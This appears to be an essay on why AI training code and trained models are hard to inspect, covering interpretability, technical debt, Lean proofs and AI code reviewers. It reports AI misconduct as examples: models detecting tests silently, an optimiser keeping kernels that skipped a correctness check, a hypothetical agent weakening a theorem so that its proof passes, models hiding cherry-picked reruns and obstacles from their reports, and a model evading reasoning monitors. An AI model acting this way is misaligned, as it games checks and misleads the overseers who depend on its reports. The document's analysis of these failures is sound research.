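Even flawless training code can produce a model that does the wrong thing. Suppose a programmer trains a network to recognise leap years and gives it every year from 1901 to 2099 with the right answer. The network will probably learn to check only for divisibility by four, because nothing in the data contradicts that rule, and it will get 2100 wrong. A reviewer could read every line of the training code without finding the error, because the code itself is correct.

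In this case the programmer could have written down the century rule and tested it, but usually nobody can write down such a rule. Drawing on their experience as engineers at Google, Sculley, Holt and colleagues pointed out in *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (2015) that developers need machine learning precisely when they cannot express the desired behavior in ordinary code without relying on data. A full specification of the model would make much of the training unnecessary.

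Developers therefore test a sample of the model's behavior. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* says that nobody can put a model in every possible situation, so the company relies on evaluations in more limited settings. These can mislead if the model recognizes that it is in a test. OpenAI studied models prone to "metagaming", which roughly means reasoning about the test instead of just doing the task. These models respected warnings more often in real use than in tests, the opposite of what OpenAI expected. Models that did better in the tests also tended to do better in real use, so the tests were still useful for comparing models, but less useful for predicting how often a model would misbehave.

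Developers would depend less on such tests if they could read a model the way they read code. A programmer can often work out what a line of Python does without reading the rest of the file, because the language defines what the line means, whereas a single weight has no meaning apart from the other weights and the operations that use it.

Anthropic's interpretability team long aimed to explain networks completely, by breaking them into understandable components and describing how those components interact. This has proven difficult, and Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that the team now concentrates on work that can help with safety within about 18 months. Translating a model's internal activity into text is going better, and Anthropic already bases some of its monitors on it, but Lindsey does not consider these tools reliable enough to be the main defense.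 They are increasingly needed because newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning. Google DeepMind's team described a similar move away from full reverse-engineering a year earlier, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to translate a language model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing an input, into plain language. One copy of the model describes the activations in words, and another tries to reconstruct the numbers from that description. Training rewards both copies when the reconstruction is accurate. Before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, this method helped auditors find cases in which the model had detected that it was being tested but had not mentioned it. The researchers confirmed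 these findings by other methods because the training does not directly reward true descriptions. Each description also covers only one input, whereas a programmer who understands a leap-year function knows what it will do with any year.

A convincing explanation of a network can also be false. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* that several common methods produce plausible explanations even for networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. (The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which a standard analysis of brain scans found signs of social emotion in a dead salmon.) They want researchers to test each explanation against alternatives, as scientists do with other statistical findings.

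Some researchers are more hopeful. Cammarata's working hypothesis, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, is that most neurons in modern networks have one understandable job. According to preliminary figures quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz in *I Can See Everything*, this holds for roughly 90% of the neuron "poles" (the directions in which a neuron can respond) in Qwen3-32B, a small open language model, while 2% to 4% remain unexplained. Mowshowitz considers this an important advance but does not think it means researchers will soon understand whole networks. Even if Cammarata is right, researchers still have to work out how a very large number of neurons combine to produce a decision.

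If Cammarata is right, a silent fault also misled researchers who study how neural networks work. Much of the early evidence that neurons mix unrelated concepts came from InceptionV1, an image classifier whose last layer had almost no understandable neurons. Cammarata blames ordinary flaws in its architecture. He finds that with later architectural improvements, and the same network size and training data, at least 99% of the neurons in that layer are easy to interpret. InceptionV1 classified images well, so its scores didn't reveal the flaws.

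### Parts that depend on each other and on data

Programmers usually limit the effects of a change by dividing software into parts with clear boundaries. They can rewrite a leap-year function, for example, and the rest of the program will work as before if the function still gives the same answers. Sculley and colleagues found such boundaries very hard to maintain around a trained model, and summarized the problem as the rule "Changing Anything Changes Everything".

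Training sets the weight on each input based on all the others, so a change to one input can change the best weights for the rest. Suppose a model is trained to forecast electricity demand using a thermometer that reads two degrees too high. If another team repairs the thermometer, the model's forecasts will be those for days two degrees colder than the real ones. The repair is correct, passes its own tests and deserves approval in review, but it makes the forecasts worse until someone retrains the model.

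Improving one model can also make a group of models worse. Suppose three models vote on nine yes-or-no questions. The first gets questions 1 to 3 wrong, the second gets 4 to 6 wrong, and the third gets 7 to 9 wrong, so the majority is right every time. An engineer then replaces the first model with a better one that gets only questions 4 and 5 wrong. The second model also gets those two wrong, so the majority is now wrong on both. A test of the new model alone would have shown only an improvement.

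Connections through data are also harder to find than connections through code. A compiler can list the parts of a program that call a function, but Sculley and colleagues had few comparable tools for data. A team might use predictions from another team's model as an input without telling anyone, and the model's owners would find out only after a change broke something.

"Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems" (2015) estimates that a mature system might contain at most 5% machine-learning code, with the rest mainly moving data in and out of that code. The settings can take up more lines than the conventional code, and they may have to account for problems such as "Feature A was incorrectly logged from 9/14 to 9/17". A rule to skip those days would not show why they were skipped. If an agent removed that rule, nothing would crash, but the next model would learn from four days of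 bad data.

Taken literally, the rule is an exaggeration. Melis and colleagues varied the settings of their best LSTM within 15% to 25% of the range they had allowed, and the vast majority of combinations stayed within 3.0 perplexity points of the best result. Wider changes quickly made the model much worse. Small changes near a good solution were therefore tolerable but not harmless, since they considered a difference of 1.0 point large enough to be real.

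Sculley and colleagues also relied on experience rather than measurements, and many of their examples fit systems that rank web pages or advertisements better than language models, which learn mostly from text. But *On AI Safety and Security Technical Debt in Engineering AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) still includes several problems from their list: entangled parts, hidden dependencies and leftover experimental code. In SpecBench, the faster kernels that agents wrote often failed to speed up the training of a whole model, which also fits the warning against judging a part on its own.

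Leftover experimental code is a particular risk when agents can try many ideas quickly. Each experiment may add a switch that turns a new method on or off. Ten switches allow 1,024 combinations, and nobody will test them all. Sculley and colleagues cite the trading firm Knight Capital, which lost $465 million in 45 minutes, apparently because obsolete experimental code behaved unexpectedly. As that case shows, the problem is not unique to machine learning, but AI researchers run a great many experiments.

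### Whether faults carry over to later systems

In 1984, the computer scientist Ken Thompson pointed out that reading a program's source code cannot show that the program is safe if the tools that built it are untrustworthy. The usual response is to rebuild the program independently with other tools and compare the results.

Checking a tool by rebuilding its output independently and comparing the results is harder with a trained model. Two untampered training runs produce different weights, as Melis and colleagues found even with the same seed, so a mismatch would not show that a tool was at fault. Rebuilding a leading model would also require another enormous training run. Independent rebuilding works better for pieces of training code. If two programmers, or two unrelated models, each write a function that computes the loss, the two functions should give the same results on the same inputs,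 except for rounding.

Faults can also pass from one system to the next without anyone tampering with a tool. People reused a poor default for the forget gate for about 15 years. A language model trained on their programs could reproduce that default in new training code.

One model can also affect another through data. Sculley and colleagues describe feedback loops in which a model influences the data that will train its successor. If a shop's recommendation system rarely shows a product, few people can click on it, and the next version learns from those clicks that the product is unpopular. Separate systems can affect each other too. A bug in one company's stock-trading model could change market prices, which another company's model would then react to.

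Faults may be hardest to notice in code that measures a model's performance. If the same flawed program scores an old model and a new one, comparing their scores will not reveal the flaw. Developers may even keep changes that exploit it. Sakana AI's search, for example, kept kernels that avoided the correctness check.

All this makes it plausible that faults carry over from one generation of AI systems to the next, but it doesn't show that they get worse, as they do in Anthropic's scenario of compounding misalignment. The feedback loops that Sculley and colleagues describe are mostly illustrations, and the forget-gate fault did not get worse as people copied it. Later systems can also find faults that earlier developers missed.

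Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that Anthropic found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems in 2026. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the number was typical of what AI-driven searches were finding across the industry. Security holes are silent faults too, since software can run normally for years before someone exploits one. The figure shows that many faults had survived the company's earlier checks. Mathur does not report whether people or Claude wrote the faulty code, or how much of it trains models or runs them for users, so the figure can't show that generated code is less secure than human-written code.

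Anthropic is also replacing outside software with its own, which Claude helps to develop. This should give attackers fewer ways in through other people's code. But Claude will then have helped to develop more of the tools that Anthropic uses to build new Claude models, so a blind spot in Claude could affect both the tools and the new models.

### Records, reruns and benchmarks

AI developers can also find faults in ways that most programmers can't. They log the loss throughout training, save checkpoints (copies of the weights at different stages), and run many benchmarks on each model. OpenAI tracks signs of misalignment from step to step during reinforcement learning and runs the same sets of tests on each new generation of models. If an unwanted behavior appears in one checkpoint but not in the one before, investigators can focus on what happened between them.

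Some useful checks require no understanding of the model. Sculley and colleagues recommend comparing how often a model predicts each outcome with how often that outcome occurs. If 20% of messages are spam, a filter that suddenly marks 35% of messages as spam probably has a fault. A filter that marked a random 20% of messages would pass, so the check is weak, but it can quickly reveal that the data or the code has changed.

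But records help only if someone makes the right comparison. Researchers had measured LSTMs for years, and most had not noticed the forget-gate problem. Jozefowicz and colleagues could test that setting by retraining small networks, but developers of the largest models cannot repeat a full training run for every questionable line of code. They have to try changes on smaller models first, and Sculley and colleagues warn that small-scale results rarely reflect what happens at full scale.

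Outsiders are beginning to examine the records of full-scale runs. On November 16, 2026, OpenAI signed agreements with four independent assessors, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the company's promise of access to checkpoints, source code, training data, monitoring systems and the people responsible, depending on what each evaluation needs. A six-person team from Apollo will spend four months at the company. One claim it will assess is that training did not encourage models to work covertly against their developers. The team could not check this claim from the code alone, because the answer also depends on the data, the rewards and what the model learned from them. Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements but objects that they fall short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised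 in September. OpenAI can also ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence from its public reports, but not simply because a finding is unfavorable.

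## Whether proofs and AI reviewers can stand in for human reading

Outside assessors can spend months on one company's records, but engineers have to approve new code every day. They have usually done this by reading each change, but agents now write more than people can read. Developers hope that proofs, AI reviewers and AI-written explanations can make up for this. A proof makes it safer to use code that people cannot or did not read. An AI reviewer reads code that people have not. An explanation could make code readable or give the reasons for it, if the explanation is true.

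### How much people can read

Mike Krieger, Anthropic's chief product officer, said in February 2026 that his colleagues regularly produce changes of 2,000 to 3,000 lines, according to The Indian Express' *Claude writing Claude*. A reviewer who spent ten seconds on each line, which is fast for code they have to understand, would need about 5.6 to 8.3 hours for one such change, or roughly a working day.

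Having a person read all the code is impractical for larger projects. Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* reports that 16 agents wrote a 100,000-line compiler for about $20,000, with nobody actively steering them. At ten seconds a line, reading it once would take a reviewer about 280 hours, or seven working weeks. At $70 an hour, that would cost about as much as the compiler did to write.

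In *Agentic Code Review*, Osmani (2026) cites figures from Faros AI, which tracked 22,000 developers as their teams adopted more AI. The median review time grew more than fivefold, and the number of changes merged without review rose by 31%. Osmani thinks reviewers fell behind without anyone deciding to stop reviewing. The exact figures deserve some caution because Faros sells products to these teams and other things may have changed while they adopted AI. But Anthropic reports the same review bottleneck and has no obvious reason to exaggerate it.

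A team can also slow down the writing of code. *The Final Bottleneck*, a programmer's essay from February 2026, points out that a queue grows without limit if work arrives faster than people can handle it. OpenClaw, an open-source project, had more than 2,500 proposed changes waiting. Another project, Pi, automatically closes proposals from people its maintainers don't already trust. The essay argues that machines cannot be held accountable, so whoever is responsible for the code has to understand it.

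Someone can be responsible for code without reading all of it, just as a factory owner answers for every bolt but inspects only a sample. If reviewers read a random 5% of changes, they can estimate how often the code is faulty, but about 95% of the faulty changes will still get through. Osmani therefore recommends reading most carefully where a mistake would do the most harm, such as in payments. This is good advice for an online shop, but it is harder to follow in training code, where the harmful line may look as minor as the starting value of an LSTM's forget gate.

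### A proof that nobody has to read

Formal verification would let reviewers skip most of the code. There is a shortcut for leap years that replaces 100 with 25 and 400 with 16. In Lean, de Moura's programming language and proof checker, a programmer could set out the readable rule, the shortcut and the claim that they agree:

```
def leap (y : Nat) : Bool := y % 4 == 0 && (y % 100 != 0 || y % 400 == 0)
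def fast (y : Nat) : Bool := y % 4 == 0 && (y % 25 != 0 || y % 16 == 0)
theorem same (y : Nat) : fast y = leap y := by
  -- the proof goes here
```

`Nat` means any whole number from 0 upward, `&&` means "and", and `||` means "or". The function `leap` is the specification, `fast` is the program, and `same` is the claim that the two give the same answer for every year.

The proof needs three cases:

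1. If 4 does not divide the year, both functions return false.
2. If 4 divides the year but 25 does not, then 100 does not divide it either, and both return true.
3. If both 4 and 25 divide the year, then so does 100. The specification now asks whether 400 divides the year. Since 400 = 16 × 25 and 25 already divides the year, this is the same as asking whether 16 does, which is what the shortcut asks.

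Every year falls into one of these cases, so the argument covers them all.

An agent would write this argument as a series of commands. Lean expands them into a complete chain of small steps, and its kernel, the small core of the checker, checks that each step follows from the rules of logic. The software that produces the chain doesn't have to be simple or reliable, because the kernel will reject any chain with an invalid step.

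A reviewer therefore has to read `leap` and the statement of `same`, but can skip `fast` and the proof. The proof does not record why the team wanted a faster function or whether the team still needs one, so the code remains largely "opaque" in the third sense, that people don't know the reasons for it.

### Proofs that AI systems can now write

Mathematics offers the clearest sign that proofs now take far less human work. Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published a 129-page proof in 1995, and in 2024 mathematicians began putting it into Lean, a project they expected to take years. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem* describes how dozens of Claude agents did this in 11 days in August 2026.

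The agents wrote 13 million lines of Lean and proved 29,500 intermediate theorems. Reading those lines at ten seconds each would take one person about 18 working years. During the successful run, people only occasionally told the agents which part to do next. Earlier attempts had failed because the agents lost track of the project. They succeeded after moving to Prove2Me, a platform that records which theorems depend on which.

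Nobody had to read the 13 million lines to accept the result. Lean checked the proof, and another program confirmed that the final theorem matched the statement of Fermat's Last Theorem in Mathlib, the main public library of Lean mathematics. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean* adds that the proof relies only on Lean's three standard axioms and contains no `sorry`, the word Lean users write where a proof is missing.

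In November, 1,000 agents running an early version of Claude Fable 5.2 produced another proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 28.7 hours. A Russian news report, *Anthropic заставила 1000 ИИ-агентов самостоятельно восстановить доказательство теоремы Ферма за 28,7 часа* (2026), says the new proof was a seventh as long as the earlier one and took a third of the output. One lead agent divided up the work. About 750 agents worked through a tree of 2,418 smaller tasks for the hardest part. An agent had earlier given that part less than a 1% chance of being completed.

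The two times are not directly comparable, because the second team started with an outline of the argument, the definitions it needed, 59 intermediate results to aim for and 47 lemmas from the earlier work. The first run produced about six billion tokens (the chunks of text AI companies use to measure output), so the second produced about two billion. Mediasat's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 AI models* (2026) gives a list price of $40 per million output tokens, at which the second run would cost roughly $80,000, not counting input. Most proofs about everyday programs need far less mathematics than Fermat's theorem.

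The agents had a published human proof to follow, and its final statement was a single line that mathematicians have agreed on for centuries. Verifying a new program is different because it has neither a published proof nor an agreed statement of what to prove. In his own demonstration, de Moura gave Claude Code a file with a definition and a theorem, and it found the proof, but he had already defined what "correct" meant.

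### What a proof leaves for people to read

Someone still has to read the specification, and a small slip there can make a proof worthless. Suppose an agent that could not prove `same` changed the statement to this:

```
theorem same (y : Nat) (h : y < y) : fast y = leap y
```

The addition in brackets restricts the claim to years that are less than themselves. No such years exist, so the theorem is true whatever `fast` does, and Lean would accept a proof of it even if `fast` classified every year as a leap year. A hurried reader could easily mistake this theorem for the original.

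Rute (2025), writing on the Lean community's forum, warned about contradictory assumptions of this kind, though he thought AI systems had rarely exploited such quirks so far. He also worried about added axioms, statements that Lean accepts without proof, and estimated that each one makes a proof twice as hard to trust. A language model may also replace the problem with an easier one and prove that, without showing that the two are equivalent. Jones (2026), in *Bugs in LLM generated proofs*, considers this error particularly insidious. Anthropic guarded against such errors by comparing its final theorem with the one in Mathlib, a public library, but a company that asks for a new program has no such reference to compare it with.

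A proof checker can be wrong too. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) shows Lean 4.33.1 accepting a nonsensical proof of that theorem. The fault was in a function that cuts pieces out of text, outside Lean's kernel. Trail of Bits found it while trying out GPT-5.6 for code review.

An earlier fault was in the kernel itself. On July 25, 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem about whole numbers. The disproof exploited a mistake in how the kernel handled certain nested definitions. Three days later, Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of "false", from which anyone could derive any statement. Lean's developers published a fix within an hour of his report, according to the account quoted by skybrian in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*.

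Faults in the checker are a smaller worry than a bad specification, because developers can fix a fault once for everyone and then recheck old proofs, whereas each new program needs its own specification. But an agent that keeps trying until Lean accepts its proof is searching for anything Lean will accept, much as Sakana AI's system searched for anything that scored well on its timer.

Proofs also cover only what they describe. Testers found two bugs in one program with Lean proofs, and neither contradicted a proof. The first bug, in a part of the program that had no specification, let an attacker stop the program from working. The second was a memory error in the C++ code that supports Lean programs while they run.

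Some training code has a clear specification, so an engineer could ask for a proof that no test example appears in the training data, that a restarted run continues exactly where it stopped, or that a fast kernel matches a slow one to within a stated rounding error. That rounding error has to be set carefully, because a generous allowance let some of Sakana AI's wrong kernels pass.

Developers want code that trains a good model, but nobody has a formal definition of that. An LSTM program can be proved to follow the LSTM's equations whether its forget gate bias starts at 0 or at 1, even though 1 is the better starting value. An engineer could add that value to the specification, but only after learning that it was better, and would then no longer need the proof to find the fault.

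### What AI reviewers catch

An AI reviewer doesn't need a formal specification. It reads a proposed change, usually with some of the surrounding code, and comments on possible faults. At Anthropic, an automated Claude reviewer checks proposed changes for bugs and security flaws before they can merge. In a later retrospective test, the company found that the reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on claude.ai, its chatbot's website, if it had reviewed every change.

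That share covers only bugs that had already got past the engineers and their tests, which were probably harder to find than most. Suppose, with invented numbers, that engineers write 100 bugs, catch 80, and let 20 through to cause incidents. An AI reviewer that finds a third of those 20 reduces the incidents to about 13, a substantial gain. But the test doesn't show how many of the other 80 it would have found without the engineers. If a company dropped human review, it would have about 17 incidents if the AI reviewer found 76 of those 80, and about 53 if it found 40. Anthropic's result is therefore a good reason to add an AI reviewer, but it isn't evidence for or against removing the human ones.

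The sample also leaves out silent faults. The test included only bugs that had caused an incident people noticed on a website, and the worst mistakes in training code may never cause one.

A reviewer's false alarms matter as well as the bugs it catches, since a reviewer that flagged every line would catch every bug. Osmani reports that Anthropic's engineers marked under 1% of the findings from the company's AI reviewer as incorrect, and that the share of changes that received a substantive review rose from 16% to 54%. The true error rate is probably a little higher than 1% suggests, since a busy engineer may ignore a bad comment instead of marking it. The 16% figure suggests that most changes got little more than a glance before the tool existed.

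Results for other products vary with the code they review. In one benchmark that Osmani cites, Greptile caught 82% of the bugs and CodeRabbit caught 44%, but Greptile raised more false alarms. When an engineer tried both on real changes, Greptile raised almost no false alarms about correctness. A team therefore has to test a reviewer on the team's own code to know how well it works there.

AI systems are now especially good at finding security holes. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that this model found 89.6% of 1,829 vulnerabilities that other people had already published, and missed about 190. The selection here works in the opposite direction from Anthropic's incidents, because the test includes only holes that someone had already found. Mozilla's experience gives some idea of how many remain. Its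 engineers searched Firefox with successive Claude models throughout 2026. Although each round left fewer and subtler bugs, Mythos 5.2 still found roughly twice as much as its immediate predecessor had, so there was plenty left to find after the earlier models had nothing more to report.

Finding a fault helps only if someone acts on it. In *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, a Princeton team describes two agents that spent up to six days on questions from unpublished AI papers. AI reviewers raised many of the problems that human experts later raised. The agents added caveats to their papers but continued in the same direction, and the experts rejected both papers. These are only two cases, and research papers are harder to repair than code, but they show that work can turn out badly despite good reviews if the agent that did it also decides how to respond to criticism.

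Osmani thinks AI reviewers have another weakness, which he does not expect to go away soon. They comment on the code they are given but rarely catch a requirement that nobody wrote down, and they cannot determine whether the change was worth making. He would let them review nearly everything first, but still have a person review the parts that could do serious harm.

### Shared blind spots

How much a second reviewer helps depends on whether the two miss the same bugs. If each misses 10% of bugs and their mistakes are unrelated, only 1% get past both, but if they miss exactly the same bugs, 10% still get through.

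Software engineers faced this problem long before language models. Designers of safety-critical systems hoped to have separate teams write several versions of a program and let the versions vote, since separate teams seemed unlikely to make the same mistake. In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested that assumption by running 27 programs, which students had written independently from one specification, on a million inputs. The programs were very reliable individually, but at least two failed together on 1,255 inputs, far more often than they would have if their mistakes had been unrelated. Some parts of a problem are harder than others, and capable people make mistakes on the same parts.

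Something similar happened with Lean. Its users can check a proof with a second program, Nanoda, which other people wrote so that a mistake in one checker would show up in the other. Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* reports that Nanoda also accepted the false disproof of the Collatz conjecture. De Moura's call for several independent checkers is still sensible, since a second checker will catch any mistake it doesn't share with the first, but approval from both is weaker evidence than it appears.

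There is reason to expect the same of AI reviewers, because language models learn from much of the same text. When the writer and the reviewer are models from the same company, they may also have learned the same bad habits. Mediasat describes a prototype operating system that more than 1,000 Fable 5.2 agents wrote, tested and reviewed over eight days. It boots on a laptop, so the arrangement can produce working software, but if Fable 5.2 has a blind spot, all of those agents have it. Osmani calls the confidence people get from such a loop "borrowed", because no person in it has understood anything.

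The available measurements are mixed. Osmani cites an engineer who ran four AI review tools on 146 real changes. The tools flagged 617 places in the code. Of these, 93.4% were flagged by only one tool, about 6% by two, and none by all four. Osmani takes this as a reason to run at least two different tools, and the data support that, since a team with a single tool would have missed most of what the others found.

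Low overlap between reviewers is also a warning that they may be missing many bugs. Ecologists estimate how many fish are in a pond by marking and releasing one catch, then counting the marked fish in a second. The same method works for bugs. If two reviewers each find 100 bugs and 50 are the same, the estimated total is 100 × 100 / 50 = 200. If only six are the same, the estimate is nearly 1,700, and the two reviewers together have found about 12% of them. The method assumes that all bugs are equally easy to find and that all the findings are real, which is not true here. The tools also look for different kinds of problem, which makes the estimate too high. Still, when reviewers hardly overlap, a likely explanation is that each finds only a small part of what there is. Comparing the tools also won't reveal any bugs that every tool misses.

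Models seem to overlap more on serious bugs. Help Net Security relays an unnamed security firm's report that one in six of the confirmed bugs Mythos 5.2 found were missed by all the other leading models the firm tried, which means at least one of them found each of the rest. That is high agreement, but the firm pooled the other models' findings, and a larger pool is bound to include more of the same bugs. Neither result measures how often a reviewer misses a bug in code that a related model wrote, which is what matters most to an AI company. A company could test this by planting bugs in its agents' code, as Oertel and colleagues did to test people, and checking whether reviewers from different developers miss the same ones.

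### Explanations written by AI

AI reviewers give people a verdict on code, but someone who has to change the code needs to understand it. AI systems can now write very readable explanations of code, but how far people can rely on an explanation depends on whether something checks it.

Video games provide the best case for letting proofs and AI reviewers stand in for human reading. A finished game normally reaches its players as machine instructions, without source code. In October 2026, 404 Media reported that hobbyists were using AI to rebuild the source code of commercial games, which used to take volunteer teams years. This gives people a way to read code they otherwise couldn't, and it works well because a computer can check the result by turning the rebuilt code back into machine instructions and comparing them with the original game.

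That check covers only what the code does. A compiler discards comments and most names, so if an AI system rebuilt a leap-year function but named it `is_weekend` and described it as part of a calendar display, the instructions would still match. The finished game doesn't contain the original programmers' reasons either, so the model has to guess at them. The guesses may be good, but they aren't tested by the comparison that makes the rest trustworthy.

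Explanations of research are much harder to check, and the record there is worse. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which the research group Epoch AI asked two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, to invent a training method as good as a recent one by human researchers. Each had 3,000 hours of graphics processor time. After corrections, Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain, and Fable 5's method brought no improvement.

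Their written reports made the work look better than it was. Both models had rerun nearly identical training runs, so that chance would make a useless method look better. If results vary randomly with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten runs will on average make a worthless method look about 1.5 points better than it is. Sol's report did not mention the reruns, and Fable 5's mentioned them only in passing and for some of the measurements. Both reports described the methods in detail without making clear that they did little or that other people had already invented them. Owen and Bye note that the reports were not directly untrue. Still, a researcher who relied on them would have misunderstood why the scores had gone up.

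A newer model, GPT-6 Astra, scored higher on the same task, but its training data probably included the human researchers' paper. The model based its method on theirs, but its report did not mention this and so lacked the kind of reason that Naur thought programmers needed.

The problem also arises outside ambitious research. Mowshowitz, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's finding that both of these November 2026 models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave known obstacles out of reports on their work. Suppose an agent cannot find the file of test years for a leap-year function, makes up four years of its own, and reports that all tests pass. The report is accurate, but the engineer will believe that the function was tested on the years in the file.

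Epoch AI's researchers discovered the reruns by reading the models' working notes, in which Fable 5 described some of its runs as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Osmani similarly proposes that agents writing ordinary code attach a log of their goals and the options they ruled out. Agents usually consider several options before they write a change, but developers then discard that reasoning. He argues that a log would save reviewers from having to reconstruct it.

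Such logs would help with the third sense of "opaque" and are more useful than a summary written afterwards. But a log that an agent writes for its reviewer is another report, and the agent has the same incentive to leave things out. The unpolished notes are more revealing, though they may become less revealing over time. In some tests, OpenAI found GPT-6.2 Astra better than its predecessor at evading monitors that read its reasoning. The company also lists misleading accounts of experiments among the ways a model could corrupt AI research, and warns that such contributions may look like ordinary work.

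Engineers can get more from an explanation by testing it as a prediction. If an agent writes that it started the forget gate at 1 so that the network could learn long-range connections sooner, an engineer can train two small networks, one with that setting and one without, and see whether the first learns those connections sooner. The test takes a few lines of code and some computing time, and it works whether the explanation came from a person or a model. An explanation that predicts nothing, such as "improves robustness", can't be tested this way.
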